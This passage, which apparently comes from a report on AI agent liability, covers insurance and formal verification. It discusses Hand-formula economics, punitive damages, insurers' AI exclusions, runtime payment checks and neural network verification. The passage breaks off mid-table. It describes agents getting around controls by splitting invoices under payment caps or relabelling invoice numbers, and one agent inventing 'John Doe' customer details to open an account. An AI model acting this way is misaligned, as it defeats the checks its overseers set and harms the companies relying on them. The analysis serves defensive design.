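Liability deters only companies that can pay. Suppose a company's agent has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in harm. Precautions costing $300,000 would halve that chance, which prevents an expected $500,000 of harm, so the Hand formula requires them. But if the company has only $100 million in assets, it can lose no more than that. The precautions then save the company only 0.05% of $100 million, or $50,000, so it skips them.

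Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because a court can order it to pay but cannot make it produce money it doesn't have. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, shows that the problem is milder under negligence. A company that takes care under that rule owes nothing even if the accident happens, so care saves it the whole of its expected liability instead of half. The example then works out as follows for companies of different sizes:

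| Company's assets | Saving from care under strict liability | Saving from care under negligence | Does it spend the $300,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $50,000 | $100,000 | Under neither rule |
| $400 million | $200,000 | $400,000 | Only under negligence |
| $1 billion | $500,000 | $1 million | Under both rules |

Strict liability is easier to apply to an opaque agent, but it deters the middle company less than negligence does. Negligence loses this advantage if a court could not tell that the company had skipped the precautions.

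Limited assets also encourage companies to run agents that cost society more than they earn. Even with precautions, this agent costs society $800,000 a year: $300,000 for the precautions and $500,000 in expected harm. If it earns only $400,000, nobody should run it. But the company with $100 million expects to pay only $100,000 in damages, so it runs the agent without precautions and makes an expected profit of $300,000.

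Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy. Suppose the law requires cover for the full $1 billion, and insurers charge a premium equal to the expected payout. The premium is $1 million without precautions and $500,000 with them, so spending $300,000 on precautions now saves the company $500,000. The company also stops running the agent that earns only $400,000. The law has to compel the company to insure because much of the premium pays for harm that the victims would otherwise bear. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends 70% of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay.

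The remedy works only if the insurer can see the precautions. If it can't, it charges the same premium whether or not the company takes them, so the company gains nothing by spending the $300,000. Insurance can then reduce care. A company with $800 million and no insurance would take care under strict liability, since care saves it $400,000, but with full cover from such an insurer it has no reason to. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, adds that these requirements may shut out people with few assets whose activities are worthwhile.

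Formal verification could help here because it is a form of care that an insurer can observe. Shavell notes that insurers may be able to inspect safety devices cheaply, but may not be able to do the same for the training of a nuclear plant's operators. A formally verified runtime check resembles a safety device, because the insurer can run the proof through a proof checker and confirm that the agent's payments go through the runtime check. The insurer will find it much harder to judge how diligently a developer trained the model.

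### Punitive damages for near misses

Some possible harms are too large for any insurer to cover, and even the richest company would be judgment-proof against them. Weil proposes making developers pay for such risks before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages when an agent causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse. In his example, an agent running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part, and some of them suffer side effects and sue. The court would award them ordinary damages, plus punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer had risked.

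Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for a plaintiff's share:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A).

N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for, C_P is the plaintiff's own loss, and C_T is the total compensable harm expected from the system. E_P measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's injury also reduce the catastrophic risk. It is 1 if measures that halve the expected injury also halve that risk, and 0.2 if they cut the risk by only 10%. E_A is the average of this measure across all compensable harms.

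Suppose releasing a system carries a one in 100,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm, N, is $100 million. It also carries a 1% chance of a near miss in which one victim loses $5 million, so C_T is $50,000. If the near miss happens, C_P is $5 million, which is 100 times C_T. With E_P equal to E_A, the punitive award is 100 times N, or $10 billion. Before release, the developer therefore faces a 1% chance of paying $10 billion, an expected cost of $100 million, equal to N.

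A developer might respond by suppressing near misses without making a catastrophe any less likely. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and says it is why the formula must give heavy weight to E_P. The formula also offers some protection because if the developer halves the chance of a near miss, C_T halves too and the award doubles to $20 billion, so the expected cost stays the same. A developer would have to eliminate near misses entirely to avoid these damages.

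The proposal also works only if near misses are much more common than catastrophes. The example assumes 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe. If there were only 10, the award would have to be $1 trillion, which nobody could pay. Weil says his proposal works at the first ratio and probably fails at the second. Even the $10 billion award would bankrupt most companies, so the framework he presented at Harvard College (2026) also includes insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

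Estimating N is harder still. Weil suggests using model evaluations to estimate whether a system could take each path to catastrophe and how likely it would be to do so. But the rule of three applies here too, so showing that a risk is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 clean and representative trials. Juries would have to rely heavily on expert judgement, and if an expert's estimate were off by a factor of ten, the award would be too.

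### What insurers have done

Insurers have so far been quicker to exclude AI than to cover it. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to outsiders, and policies that cover professional mistakes.

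Most insurers' policies did not mention AI in September, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, so insurers and policyholders are left to argue after a loss about whether an older policy applies. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the new AI exclusions too. If an agent drafts a contract and an employee sends it unread, the insurer might blame the AI for the loss and the company might blame the employee. Cyber insurers have a similar problem. They have spent years defining a hack, as Claims Journal notes in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), but an agent that deletes a database using its own valid password has not hacked it.

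Erin Kenneally says that dedicated AI policies exist but most companies have not bought one. In 2025 she warned that insurers might repeat with AI the mistakes they had made with ransomware, and she now says they are excluding AI from policies faster than they are adding it. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) also reports her figure that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the figure because her company, DLTASKOP, sells underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk. If it is roughly right, though, insurers learn little about an agent from the controls they usually look for.

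Some newer insurance ventures want to monitor agents directly. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up that raised $10 million in October 2026, plans to monitor all of a customer's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This monitoring would meet Shavell's condition that the insurer can observe care, and Harbor would lose money whenever its checks missed something. Weil and colleagues describe a less direct approach, in which insurers tie premiums to safety standards and certification. Insurers could use formal proofs in either approach, but they would not have to.

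Insurers have a further reason for caution because insurance works best when customers' losses are independent, and losses caused by AI agents may not be. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 billion claim, expects about one claim a year. If all the customers use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 trillion in one year out of a thousand. The average loss is the same, but no insurer could survive the bad year. Weil and colleagues warn that losses could be correlated in this way as long as only a few developers supply the models.

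### Whether liability pays for verification

A company that has to pay for harm should be willing to spend more on checking its agents. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) includes this effect in a model of an economy where computing power makes agents ever cheaper, while checking their work still takes scarce human expertise. In the model, a company uses an agent for a task if the agent costs less than a worker, but checks the result only if checking fits its verification budget, so work that is cheap to automate but expensive to check goes out unchecked.

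The model measures the resulting harm as

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L,

where L is the amount of work that agents do, s is the share of it that someone verifies, and τ, between 0 and 1, is how well the agents' behaviour matches what people want. With a million actions, a τ of 0.99 and an s of 0.6, 4,000 harmful actions get through. Verifying another 1% of the actions would cut this to 3,900. If each harmful action costs other people $100 and the extra verification costs $6,000, it prevents $10,000 of harm and is worth doing. But if the company pays victims only $40 per harmful action on average, it saves just $4,000 and leaves the work unchecked.

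More generally, the company raises its budget, B, until an extra dollar of verification saves only a dollar of liability:

C′(B) = ℓ(1 − τ)L × s′(B).

Here C′(B) is the cost of a slightly larger budget, s′(B) is the extra share of work the company can verify with it, and ℓ is what the company pays for each unit of harm. If ℓ falls, the company verifies less, and if ℓ is zero, the company spends as little as it can. Careful companies may also lose business, because buyers cannot tell their output from cheaper, unchecked work.

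Catalini and colleagues identify a second reason companies verify too little. A company pays the full cost of its checking, but others can use the tools and safety knowledge it produces. Making the company pay for harm it causes doesn't solve this. Weil concedes that companies are likely to neglect safety research even if they have to pay for the harm they cause. Public funding for shared tools, like ARIA's spending on proof software, addresses this problem better than liability can.

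The model is theoretical and predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. Companies might respond to liability by paying for better contracts and lawyers instead of better verification. They might also use AI to check AI, though Catalini and colleagues warn that shared blind spots would create false confidence. A computer-checked proof avoids that problem for the properties in its specification.

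### Cheaper proofs and the standard of care

Under the Hand formula, a precaution can become a duty just because it gets cheaper. Suppose the precaution in the $1 billion example is a formally verified runtime check that would reduce expected harm by $500,000. Going without the check is reasonable if experts charge $2 million to specify it and prove it correct, but becomes negligent if AI tools cut that cost to $300,000, even though the agent is no more dangerous.

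Courts may not follow the formula so readily. Weil says that under current American law a victim has to point to a well-established precaution and prove that it would have prevented the injury. A proof that an agent never exceeds its spending cap would not help someone the agent had defamed. People would still have to decide what the specification should say, however easily AI could write the proof. When an agent buys unwanted eggs, a refund will probably always be cheaper than formal verification.

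Under strict liability, courts don't have to decide when companies have a duty to obtain a formal proof, because a company that can pay damages will buy one once it costs less than the damages it would avoid. Under negligence, if courts accept a verified check as reasonable care, a company that has one may owe nothing for harms outside the specification, and then it has little reason to look for them.

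### When payment cannot replace proof

Irreversible harm can still be insurable. Nobody can unsend an email to the wrong customer, but the sender can usually pay for the damage. Damages cannot bring back the dead, but the prospect of paying them still gives companies a reason to prevent deaths. Deterrence breaks down when the harm exceeds what the company and its insurers can pay. Weil points out that in the worst cases, no court would be functioning or nobody would be left to sue.

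If near misses turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring developers to get approval before release, as drug companies must from the US Food and Drug Administration. Catalini and colleagues likewise suspect that private capital cannot insure the systemic effects of near-human-level AI. Other writers go further and want liability to do little more than fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the underlying problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people.

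Payment therefore can't replace proof for the largest harms, though a regulator could instead require human approval, restrict what the agent can reach or forbid the deployment. Payment is still necessary when there is a proof, because a victim needs compensation if one of the proof's assumptions turns out to be false.

### Chilled innovation, misplaced blame and small firms

Critics of strict liability say that it would discourage useful innovation. Weil answers that if a product's benefits exceed its harms, customers will pay enough to cover the harms, so liability holds back only products whose expected harm roughly equals or exceeds their benefits. Weil assumes that developers can charge for the benefits. Suppose a medical research agent creates $10 million of benefits and $4 million of expected harm, but its developer earns only $3 million because most of the benefits go to patients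 and other researchers. The agent's benefits exceed its expected harm, but a developer liable for all the harm would expect to lose money and wouldn't run it. Herbosch sees benefits that developers can't capture as one of the few real differences between AI and ordinary products.

Governments could deal with this by subsidising the benefits, or by holding developers liable only for negligence. Haykel describes a further option, a safe harbour for companies that accept measures such as independent audits, but victims would then need compensation from elsewhere. Weil says American policy almost entirely stifled the nuclear power industry, but that policy combined a cap on liability with detailed safety rules, so the experience doesn't settle how much liability discourages innovation.

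Blame may also fall on the nearest human, a "liability sponge" who had little control over the outcome. An employee who approves prompts all day and has $50,000 in savings is less able to pay damages than most start-ups, so holding her liable would do little to deter harm or compensate victims. It would also let the company avoid responsibility for how it designed her job. Economists ask who could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. This is usually the employer, which decides how many prompts she sees and could install a runtime check. But the party with the most control isn't always held responsible. Haykel notes that in most American cases over crashes involving automated driving, the makers escaped all liability.

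Sometimes the nearest human could have prevented the harm. The reporter whose money Operator spent on eggs had logged it into his grocery account, though he never authorised it to buy anything. Shavell shows that victims who always recover in full have no financial reason to be careful, and that strict liability can give them one if it denies compensation to the careless. A milder rule would only reduce a careless user's compensation. The stranger whose hotel room was cancelled was not careless, so she would still recover her $400.

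Small firms may also have to pay for a large developer's mistakes. Weil and colleagues expect a few developers to supply the models behind most agents, and many other firms to build on those models. If a flaw in the model makes a travel company's agent cancel rooms, the travel company can neither see the flaw nor fix it. It may be too poor to compensate the victims, while the developer has the money and the knowledge. A rule could let victims sue either firm and leave the two firms to divide the damages according to who could have prevented the harm.

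Insurance can help small firms too, by letting them use AI without absorbing a large loss alone. But it may also concentrate power. Catalini and colleagues expect the best human verifiers to gather in a few large underwriters with enough capital to back agents' work, while the rest of the market relies on "best-effort automation". Small firms might then have to accept those underwriters' terms before letting their agents take high-stakes final actions.

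## What can be proved about an agent's actions today

Nobody can yet prove that a large learned model will choose its actions well, but engineers can prove a good deal about the ordinary software around it. Their proofs cover the permissions an agent holds, the runtime checks its actions must pass, and some of the code it writes. Security specialists want more of this work. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts what mattered most for AI security. Permission frameworks for agents came third and formal verification of security properties ninth. One co-author helped found a company that makes oversight tools for agents and could gain from both priorities.

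### From a proposed action to allow or block

A model produces only text, so other software has to carry out its actions. The model requests an action through a tool call, a structured message that names the action and specifies its details. A runtime check can therefore intercept the call before the software executes it.

Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers, with a limit of $10,000 per payment. The check works in four steps:

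1. The model proposes an action, such as paying $8,000 to Northfield Paper for invoice 4471.
2. The check intercepts the proposal before it reaches the bank and sorts it into fixed fields: payee, amount, currency and invoice number. If a field is missing or malformed, the check refuses the proposal.
3. The check compares the fields with a formal rule, here that the currency is dollars and the amount is above zero and at most 10,000.
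4. If the proposal meets the rule, the check sends the bank exactly those fields. Otherwise it blocks the payment and returns the reason, so that the model can propose something else.

The proof is short. Only one instruction in the check contacts the bank, and the program reaches it only after the comparison in step 3 succeeds, so no payment above $10,000 gets through, whatever the model proposes. Step 4 also matters, because if the check forwarded the model's original text instead of the fields, it might read "90.000" as ninety dollars while the bank reads it as ninety thousand.

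Suppose an invoice for $25,000 arrives. The agent proposes a single payment, the check blocks it, and the agent pays $10,000, $10,000 and $5,000 instead. The proof still holds, because every payment is within the limit. The agent may not have been trying to evade the limit, since splitting the bill is an obvious way to finish the job.

A rule on daily totals closes this gap. The check keeps a running total, like the spending cap described earlier, and allows a payment of a dollars only if

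s + a ≤ 10,000,

where s is the amount the agent has already paid that day. The first $10,000 goes through, and the check blocks the second because the total would reach $20,000.

The agent could still pay the invoice over three days, or pay $10,000 just before midnight and another $10,000 just after. A limit on any 24-hour period prevents the midnight payments, and a limit per invoice prevents the three-day split, as long as the invoice number comes from the company's own ledger. If the agent supplies the number, it can label the parts 4471-A, 4471-B and 4471-C. Tighter rules also block legitimate payments. With a daily limit of $10,000, a company that owes three suppliers $4,000 each can pay only two of them that day.

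None of these rules shows that the invoice is genuine. If a forged invoice and a genuine one have the same payee, amount and number, the check receives the same input and must return the same result. The company might also require a matching purchase order, a delivery record and a bank account already on file, and engineers could prove that the check never allows payment without all three. But an employee who enters a false delivery record could still get a false invoice paid, even though the proof holds.

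A check that can only block actions also can't make the agent do its job, since an agent that never pays anyone obeys every limit above. The company could therefore prove today that its agent will not overspend, but not that it will pay the right people on time.

### Proofs about permissions and plans

Engineers can apply the same method to the kinds of action an agent may take. In Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, the unit is a skill, a package of written instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular task. Its author lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files or contacting a website. The property to prove is

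C ⊆ D,

where D is the declared list and C is the set of capabilities that appear anywhere in the record of a session.

Metere treats the model as an adversary that might propose anything, and doesn't try to verify it. A runtime check intercepts each tool call and refuses any outside the list. The scripts need a separate check, because one permitted call might start a program that does many other things. Since scripts are ordinary code, an analyser can work out every kind of effect they could have without running them. It may list too many effects, but not too few. If all these effects fall within D, the scripts can't exceed the permissions either.

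A further step is to search for bad sequences of calls. With ten declared capabilities and one extra symbol for anything undeclared, there are 11⁸ possible sequences of eight calls, or about 214 million, and a computer can check them all. The skill's author then packages the evidence with the skill, so the company that installs it can recheck the proof without trusting the author.

The guarantee only limits a skill to the actions on its declared list. A skill that declares "make payments" may still pay a forged invoice, and a skill that declares far more than it needs still passes. Metere is a consultant describing his own framework, and he demonstrates it on a sample skill, so the work shows how someone could build such a system but not how well it performs in wide use.

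*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) systematically reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce what agents do. One tool it describes, AgentProof, checks an agent's workflow before release. It searches a map of which steps can follow which for paths that break a rule. Of 18 workflows, 27% had structural defects and 55% failed a rule about human approval. AgentProof takes less than a second to check a map of up to 5,000 steps, but it can't check a plan that the model makes while it is running.

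Another tool, VeriGuard, combines the two stages. It generates a policy for the agent, proves the policy correct in advance, and then checks the agent's actions against it at runtime. VeriGuard is the closest Dantas and colleagues found to a guarantee that covers whole plans and works on a live agent, but its policy must be finite and settled in advance.

### Translating a rule into formal language

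Before anyone can prove that a check enforces a rule, someone has to write the rule in a formal language. The accountant who knows what the company wants probably can't do this, so developers have tried using language models to translate. Dantas and colleagues consider this step the bottleneck. On the Planetarium benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning.

The benchmark uses the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which people describe a starting situation and a goal so that planning software can find a sequence of actions that leads from one to the other. The lower figure is for GPT-4o without examples, and the higher one is for the best model trained specifically for the task. GPT-4o's output was grammatically valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, so a grammar check alone would have passed most of its wrong translations.

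Newer models do much better. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on about 60 Planetarium problems. GPT-5.5 got the meaning right in 93% of cases, or 98% if it first saw a worked example, and Opus 4.7 got every one right. The models could correct their work after feedback, but at least 93% of their first attempts were already correct. The review's figures are therefore badly out of date as a measure of what models can do. The problems are formulaic, though. They involve stacking blocks, moving balls between rooms and painting floor tiles, and the descriptions are already close to the structure that PDDL needs.

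People's ordinary requests are messier. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from staff at their company, which uses planning software to test video games. More than half came from people who had never used PDDL. The available vocabulary could express only 45 of the 90 goals. For the rest, the correct response was to explain that no translation was possible. Six models from 2025 responded correctly 92% to 96% of the time.

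Each model wrote a formal goal for two to four of the 45 requests it should have turned down. This mistake is worrying when the goal is a safety rule. A model asked to ensure that an agent pays only genuine invoices might return a rule about the format of invoice numbers. Engineers could then prove that the check enforces this rule, and the company might believe it was protected against fraud.

A limit on daily totals involves numbers and time, which make translation harder to assess. Rosa and colleagues also tested translation on 60 planning problems of this kind. Between 93% and 100% of the newer models' translations passed all the working checks, which included producing a valid plan and being rated faithful by another model. Only 7% to 25% matched the experts' version exactly, though the share with the right meaning could be much higher, because the same problem can be written in several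 ways. Passing the working checks doesn't establish that the meaning is right either. When the researchers inspected 24 translations from their main experiments by hand, they agreed with the rating model, the older and smaller GPT-4.1 mini, on only 13.

These results all concern translating planning problems, which differs from translating safety rules. For rules about the order of events, Dantas and colleagues found that models write valid formulas more than 90% of the time, but the formulas capture the intended meaning less often.

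Models have scored lowest at writing specifications for programs. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, asked six models to specify 164 small programming tasks. A good specification should accept every correct result and reject wrong ones. To test this, the researchers had a model try to prove that each specification accepted a set of inputs paired with correct outputs, on average 756 pairs per task. They also used ten wrong outputs per task, and failed a specification if the model could prove that the specification accepted any of them. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 28.05% and the worst, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 1.22%.

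These scores understate how well models write specifications, because the prover may fail even if the specification is correct. Human experts also wrote specifications for all 164 tasks. When the best prover tried to prove that these accepted all the correct results, it succeeded for only 30.49% of them. A model that wrote specifications as well as the experts might therefore have scored little more than 30%, so 28% looks like a good score.

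### Blocking an action and finishing the task

A correctly written rule may still prevent the agent from finishing its work. Dantas and colleagues report two studies that measured both safety and task completion, with very different results.

The household study tested ProbGuard, which predicts violations before they happen. It uses records of how agents moved from one situation to the next in past runs to estimate how likely the current situation is to end in a violation. For example, if 30 of 100 earlier runs in which a robot left a hot stove unattended ended in a violation, ProbGuard would estimate a 30% risk. It could then intervene if that risk exceeded a chosen threshold. Unsafe behaviour fell by 65.37%, and the agents still completed 80.4% of their tasks.

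ProbGuard is useful, but about a third of the unsafe behaviour remained. Its mathematical guarantee covers the accuracy of its forecasts, not the safety of each action, and depends on records of earlier runs in the same setting. If an attacker created a new situation, those records would not cover it.

The other study, *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), found much worse results when it tested two small open models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. In one set-up, the same model also acted as a checker, comparing each proposed action with the written rules and sending back any that broke them. The checker blocked up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without breaking a rule.

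| Model and setting | Tasks completed, without and with the checker | Tasks completed safely, without and with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% and 23.3% | 0.0% and 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2% and 21.5% | 0.0% and 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% and 25.3% | 0.7% and 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9% and 5.5% | 2.6% and 2.9% |

In all four settings that Dantas and colleagues tested, the rate of safe success was at least as high with the checker as without it. Their table therefore doesn't support their conclusion that enforcement reduces this rate because agents look for other unsafe routes once a check blocks them. The rate was low mainly because the models were poor at the tasks and routinely broke rules when they did succeed. The checker was a language model with no formal proof that it worked correctly, so the study doesn't measure how a formal rule would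 perform.

In one shop task, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent broke the rules by searching for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The simulated database accepted this and gave the agent access to an account. No checker was running, so the agent wasn't reacting to a block. GPT-OSS-20B made up details or used ones it had no source for in 93.7% of its shop sessions.

As with the forged invoice, the search had a name and a postcode in the right fields, and nothing in them showed that they were false. Sah and colleagues propose a check that refuses any identifier the agent has not already obtained from a trusted lookup in the same session. An ordinary program could enforce that rule, and engineers could prove that it does. The rule would block the search for John Doe, but it would not stop a caller who gives somebody else's real details. Dantas and colleagues compared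 seven existing systems and found that none fully checks whether such identifiers are genuine.

Agent-C, another system in the review, achieved better results on the same kind of task. It enforces rules about the order of actions, such as identifying a customer before opening an account, while the model is still writing its tool call. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C steers the model to a permitted call instead of refusing. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100%, and its task success rate rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Much of the difference from Sah and colleagues' agents may be due to GPT-5 being a more capable model, but the result shows that enforcing a formal rule doesn't have to make an agent less useful.

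Formal rules can also take less computation to apply. The checker in Sah and colleagues' study at least doubled the amount of text the models processed. AgentSpec, which uses fixed rules, takes milliseconds per rule and prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents.

### How certain the evidence is

Dantas and colleagues rated nine of the field's main claims using GRADE, a scale from medical research that runs from High to Very Low. They rated seven Very Low, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures. The seven include the translation figures, the claim that enforcement reduces safe success, Agent-C's 100% compliance, and ProbGuard's early warnings. Most of the seven rest on a single study in a narrow setting.

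Only two claims reached a rating of Moderate: that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark of 2,000 cases, and that models usually write grammatically valid formulas. Neither is about whether a proof or a runtime check makes an agent safer.

Even these ratings may be too high. The reviewers started every claim at High, although the usual guidelines start studies without random assignment at Low. They acknowledge that a stricter reader should lower each rating by a level. When three of them repeated the search in September, they agreed on 11 relevant studies missing from the original 38.

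A proof that a check enforces a $10,000 limit doesn't depend on an experiment, so low certainty about these figures doesn't weaken it. But it is still unclear how often people will write the right rules, and how much harm those rules would prevent in a working business.

### When AI writes the proofs

Proofs about software used to be too expensive for most companies. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system core with 8,700 lines of code. Its main proofs took about 165,000 lines, or 19 for every line of code. Verifying the system again after adding one feature took its developers about a person-year.

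In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) describes how this problem drove him away from formal verification. He is a computer scientist at Imperial College London and had worked mainly on verification for 12 years before turning to fuzzing, which means running software on large numbers of random inputs to find bugs. Fuzzing works on programs with millions of lines, but it does not prove them correct.

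He now thinks that AI may make large proofs practical, and that models crossed a threshold in late 2025. His own evidence is a sizeable proof about which sets of data a random generator can produce. He wrote it with AI in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs that he had never used before. Models are also getting better at repairing a proof after the code changes, which would help with agents because their tools and rules change often.

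People don't have to trust the AI that writes a proof, because a simple program can check the proof. This also works for proofs about code that an agent writes. If an agent writes a program to reconcile a company's accounts, the company could refuse to run it without a proof that, say, the program never changes a past entry.

But the checker can't tell whether the theorem was the right one to prove. One of Yang and colleagues' tasks shows how easily this can go wrong. A program must sort every third number in a list, starting with the first, and leave the others where they are. Given

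5, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 2

it should return

2, 6, 3, 4, 8, 9, 5.

The full specification has three conditions. The output must contain the same numbers as the input, the numbers in between must stay in place, and every third number must be at least as large as the one three places before it. Suppose the writer forgets the first condition. Then

0, 6, 3, 0, 8, 9, 0

is also acceptable. A program that overwrites every third number with zero would meet the specification for every list, and an AI could prove it. The checker would accept the proof, because the proof is valid.

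The invoice check could fail in the same way. If its rule limited the amount to 10,000 without specifying a currency, the agent could pay 10,000 Kuwaiti dinars, worth more than $30,000.

Donaldson therefore advises particular care before letting AI write both the specification and the proof. He recommends that people review and test specifications, including by fuzzing. One way to test a specification is Yang and colleagues' method of trying out right and wrong answers. A single wrong answer containing zeros would have exposed the missing condition. Testing thus remains necessary even with a proof, but it is easier. A payment rule may be a few lines long, so an accountant can go through examples with an engineer, whereas nobody can read the billions of weights in a model.

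Some technical limits remain even when proofs become easier to produce. Donaldson doubts that AI will fundamentally change methods that search through all the states a system can be in, because the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components. The tools can also contain bugs. If there is a bug in the compiler that turns verified source code into a running program, the program may not behave as the proof says it should.

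Donaldson and his collaborators have begun a project called Keystone, funded by ARIA's programme, to verify the software that runs language models for many users at once. This software is a promising target because it has a clear specification. A model's next word is a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text, and a proof could show that the software computes this function correctly. The verified software would still deliver the model's proposal if that proposal were to pay a forged invoice.

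### Cryptographic proof of authorisation

When a bank receives a payment request from an agent, a password can show which agent sent it, but not whether the company's policy allows that particular payment.

*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) proposes that the agent attach a zero-knowledge proof to its payment request. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. The proof would be valid only for a specific agent, request, set of circumstances and version of the policy. The bank could confirm that the payment meets the policy without learning, for example, the agent's spending limit. A single-use number would stop anyone from reusing the proof for a second payment.

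The proof covers the request but not what the agent's software does afterward. The software could obtain approval to pay $8,000 to one supplier and then send the money to another, unless something else makes it carry out the approved request. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández suggest secure hardware or verifiable receipts to address this, but they leave it as an open problem. The proof also doesn't show why the model made the request. Their prototype covers only part of the scheme and doesn't yet include the circumstances of the request, and their security arguments are informal sketches.

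Such proofs could still help a court decide who pays. In a dispute over a payment, they would be strong evidence of which agent made the request and which policy allowed it. If the invoice turned out to be forged, the court would still have to decide whether the company, the developer or the bank should bear the loss.

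## What cannot be verified in a large learned model

The proofs about runtime checks hold no matter what the model proposes, because they concern only the software around it. To prove that the model itself will never propose paying a forged invoice, engineers would have to reason about its weights. They can do this for small neural networks and for some narrow properties of larger ones, but nobody has done it for the behavior of a large language model. Better methods may reduce some of the obstacles, but others have little to do with computing power.

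### Verifying a network with two neurons

A neural network passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the results, and usually applies a nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose a network takes one number, x, and uses two neurons to compute

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The specification is that f(x) never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. This is true because f(x) is the absolute value of x. But a verification tool has to establish it from the weights, for infinitely many values of x.

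The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out the range of each quantity in turn:

1. x lies between −1 and 1, and so does −x.
2. ReLU(x) therefore lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x).
3. Their sum lies between 0 and 2.

The last range is correct but too wide to prove the property. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once, but the method doesn't rule this out because it treats the two neurons as unrelated. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that methods of this family can make "stupid mistakes" but work well in practice.

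Splitting the problem at zero repairs the proof by giving two cases that cover every x. If x is zero or more, ReLU(−x) is 0 and the sum is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, ReLU(x) is 0 and the sum is −x, which is also at most 1.

In a larger network, each neuron whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases to check. Ten such neurons give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to a 91-digit number of cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Every known method that always reaches an answer can therefore take exponentially long in the worst case.

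Better bounds avoid many of the splits. A method called CROWN replaces each bend with straight lines. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two gives

(x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The x terms cancel, which proves the property without any splitting. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true functions accumulate, so the tool may still have to split.

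Loose bounds quickly get worse as networks get deeper. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for part of CROWN's calculation, the bounds moved by up to 6 in a network with four layers and by almost 800 in one with six. Memory is another limit. They also tested a network with about a billion weights but only one hidden layer. Its weights took up about 4 gigabytes, and calculating the bounds required about 27 gigabytes.

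### What tools proved in 2026

An annual competition, VNN-COMP, shows what these methods can do. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool can prove the property, find a counterexample or fail to settle the question. It gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) covers 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, so AI is already speeding up work on verification tools as well as on proofs.

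The field is also attempting more, with 24 sets of problems in the main track, compared with 16 in the 2025 competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The organisers still call neural network verification an open problem.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. These are the winner's results on five sets:

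| Network | Parameters | What the property requires | Proofs | Counterexamples | Problems |
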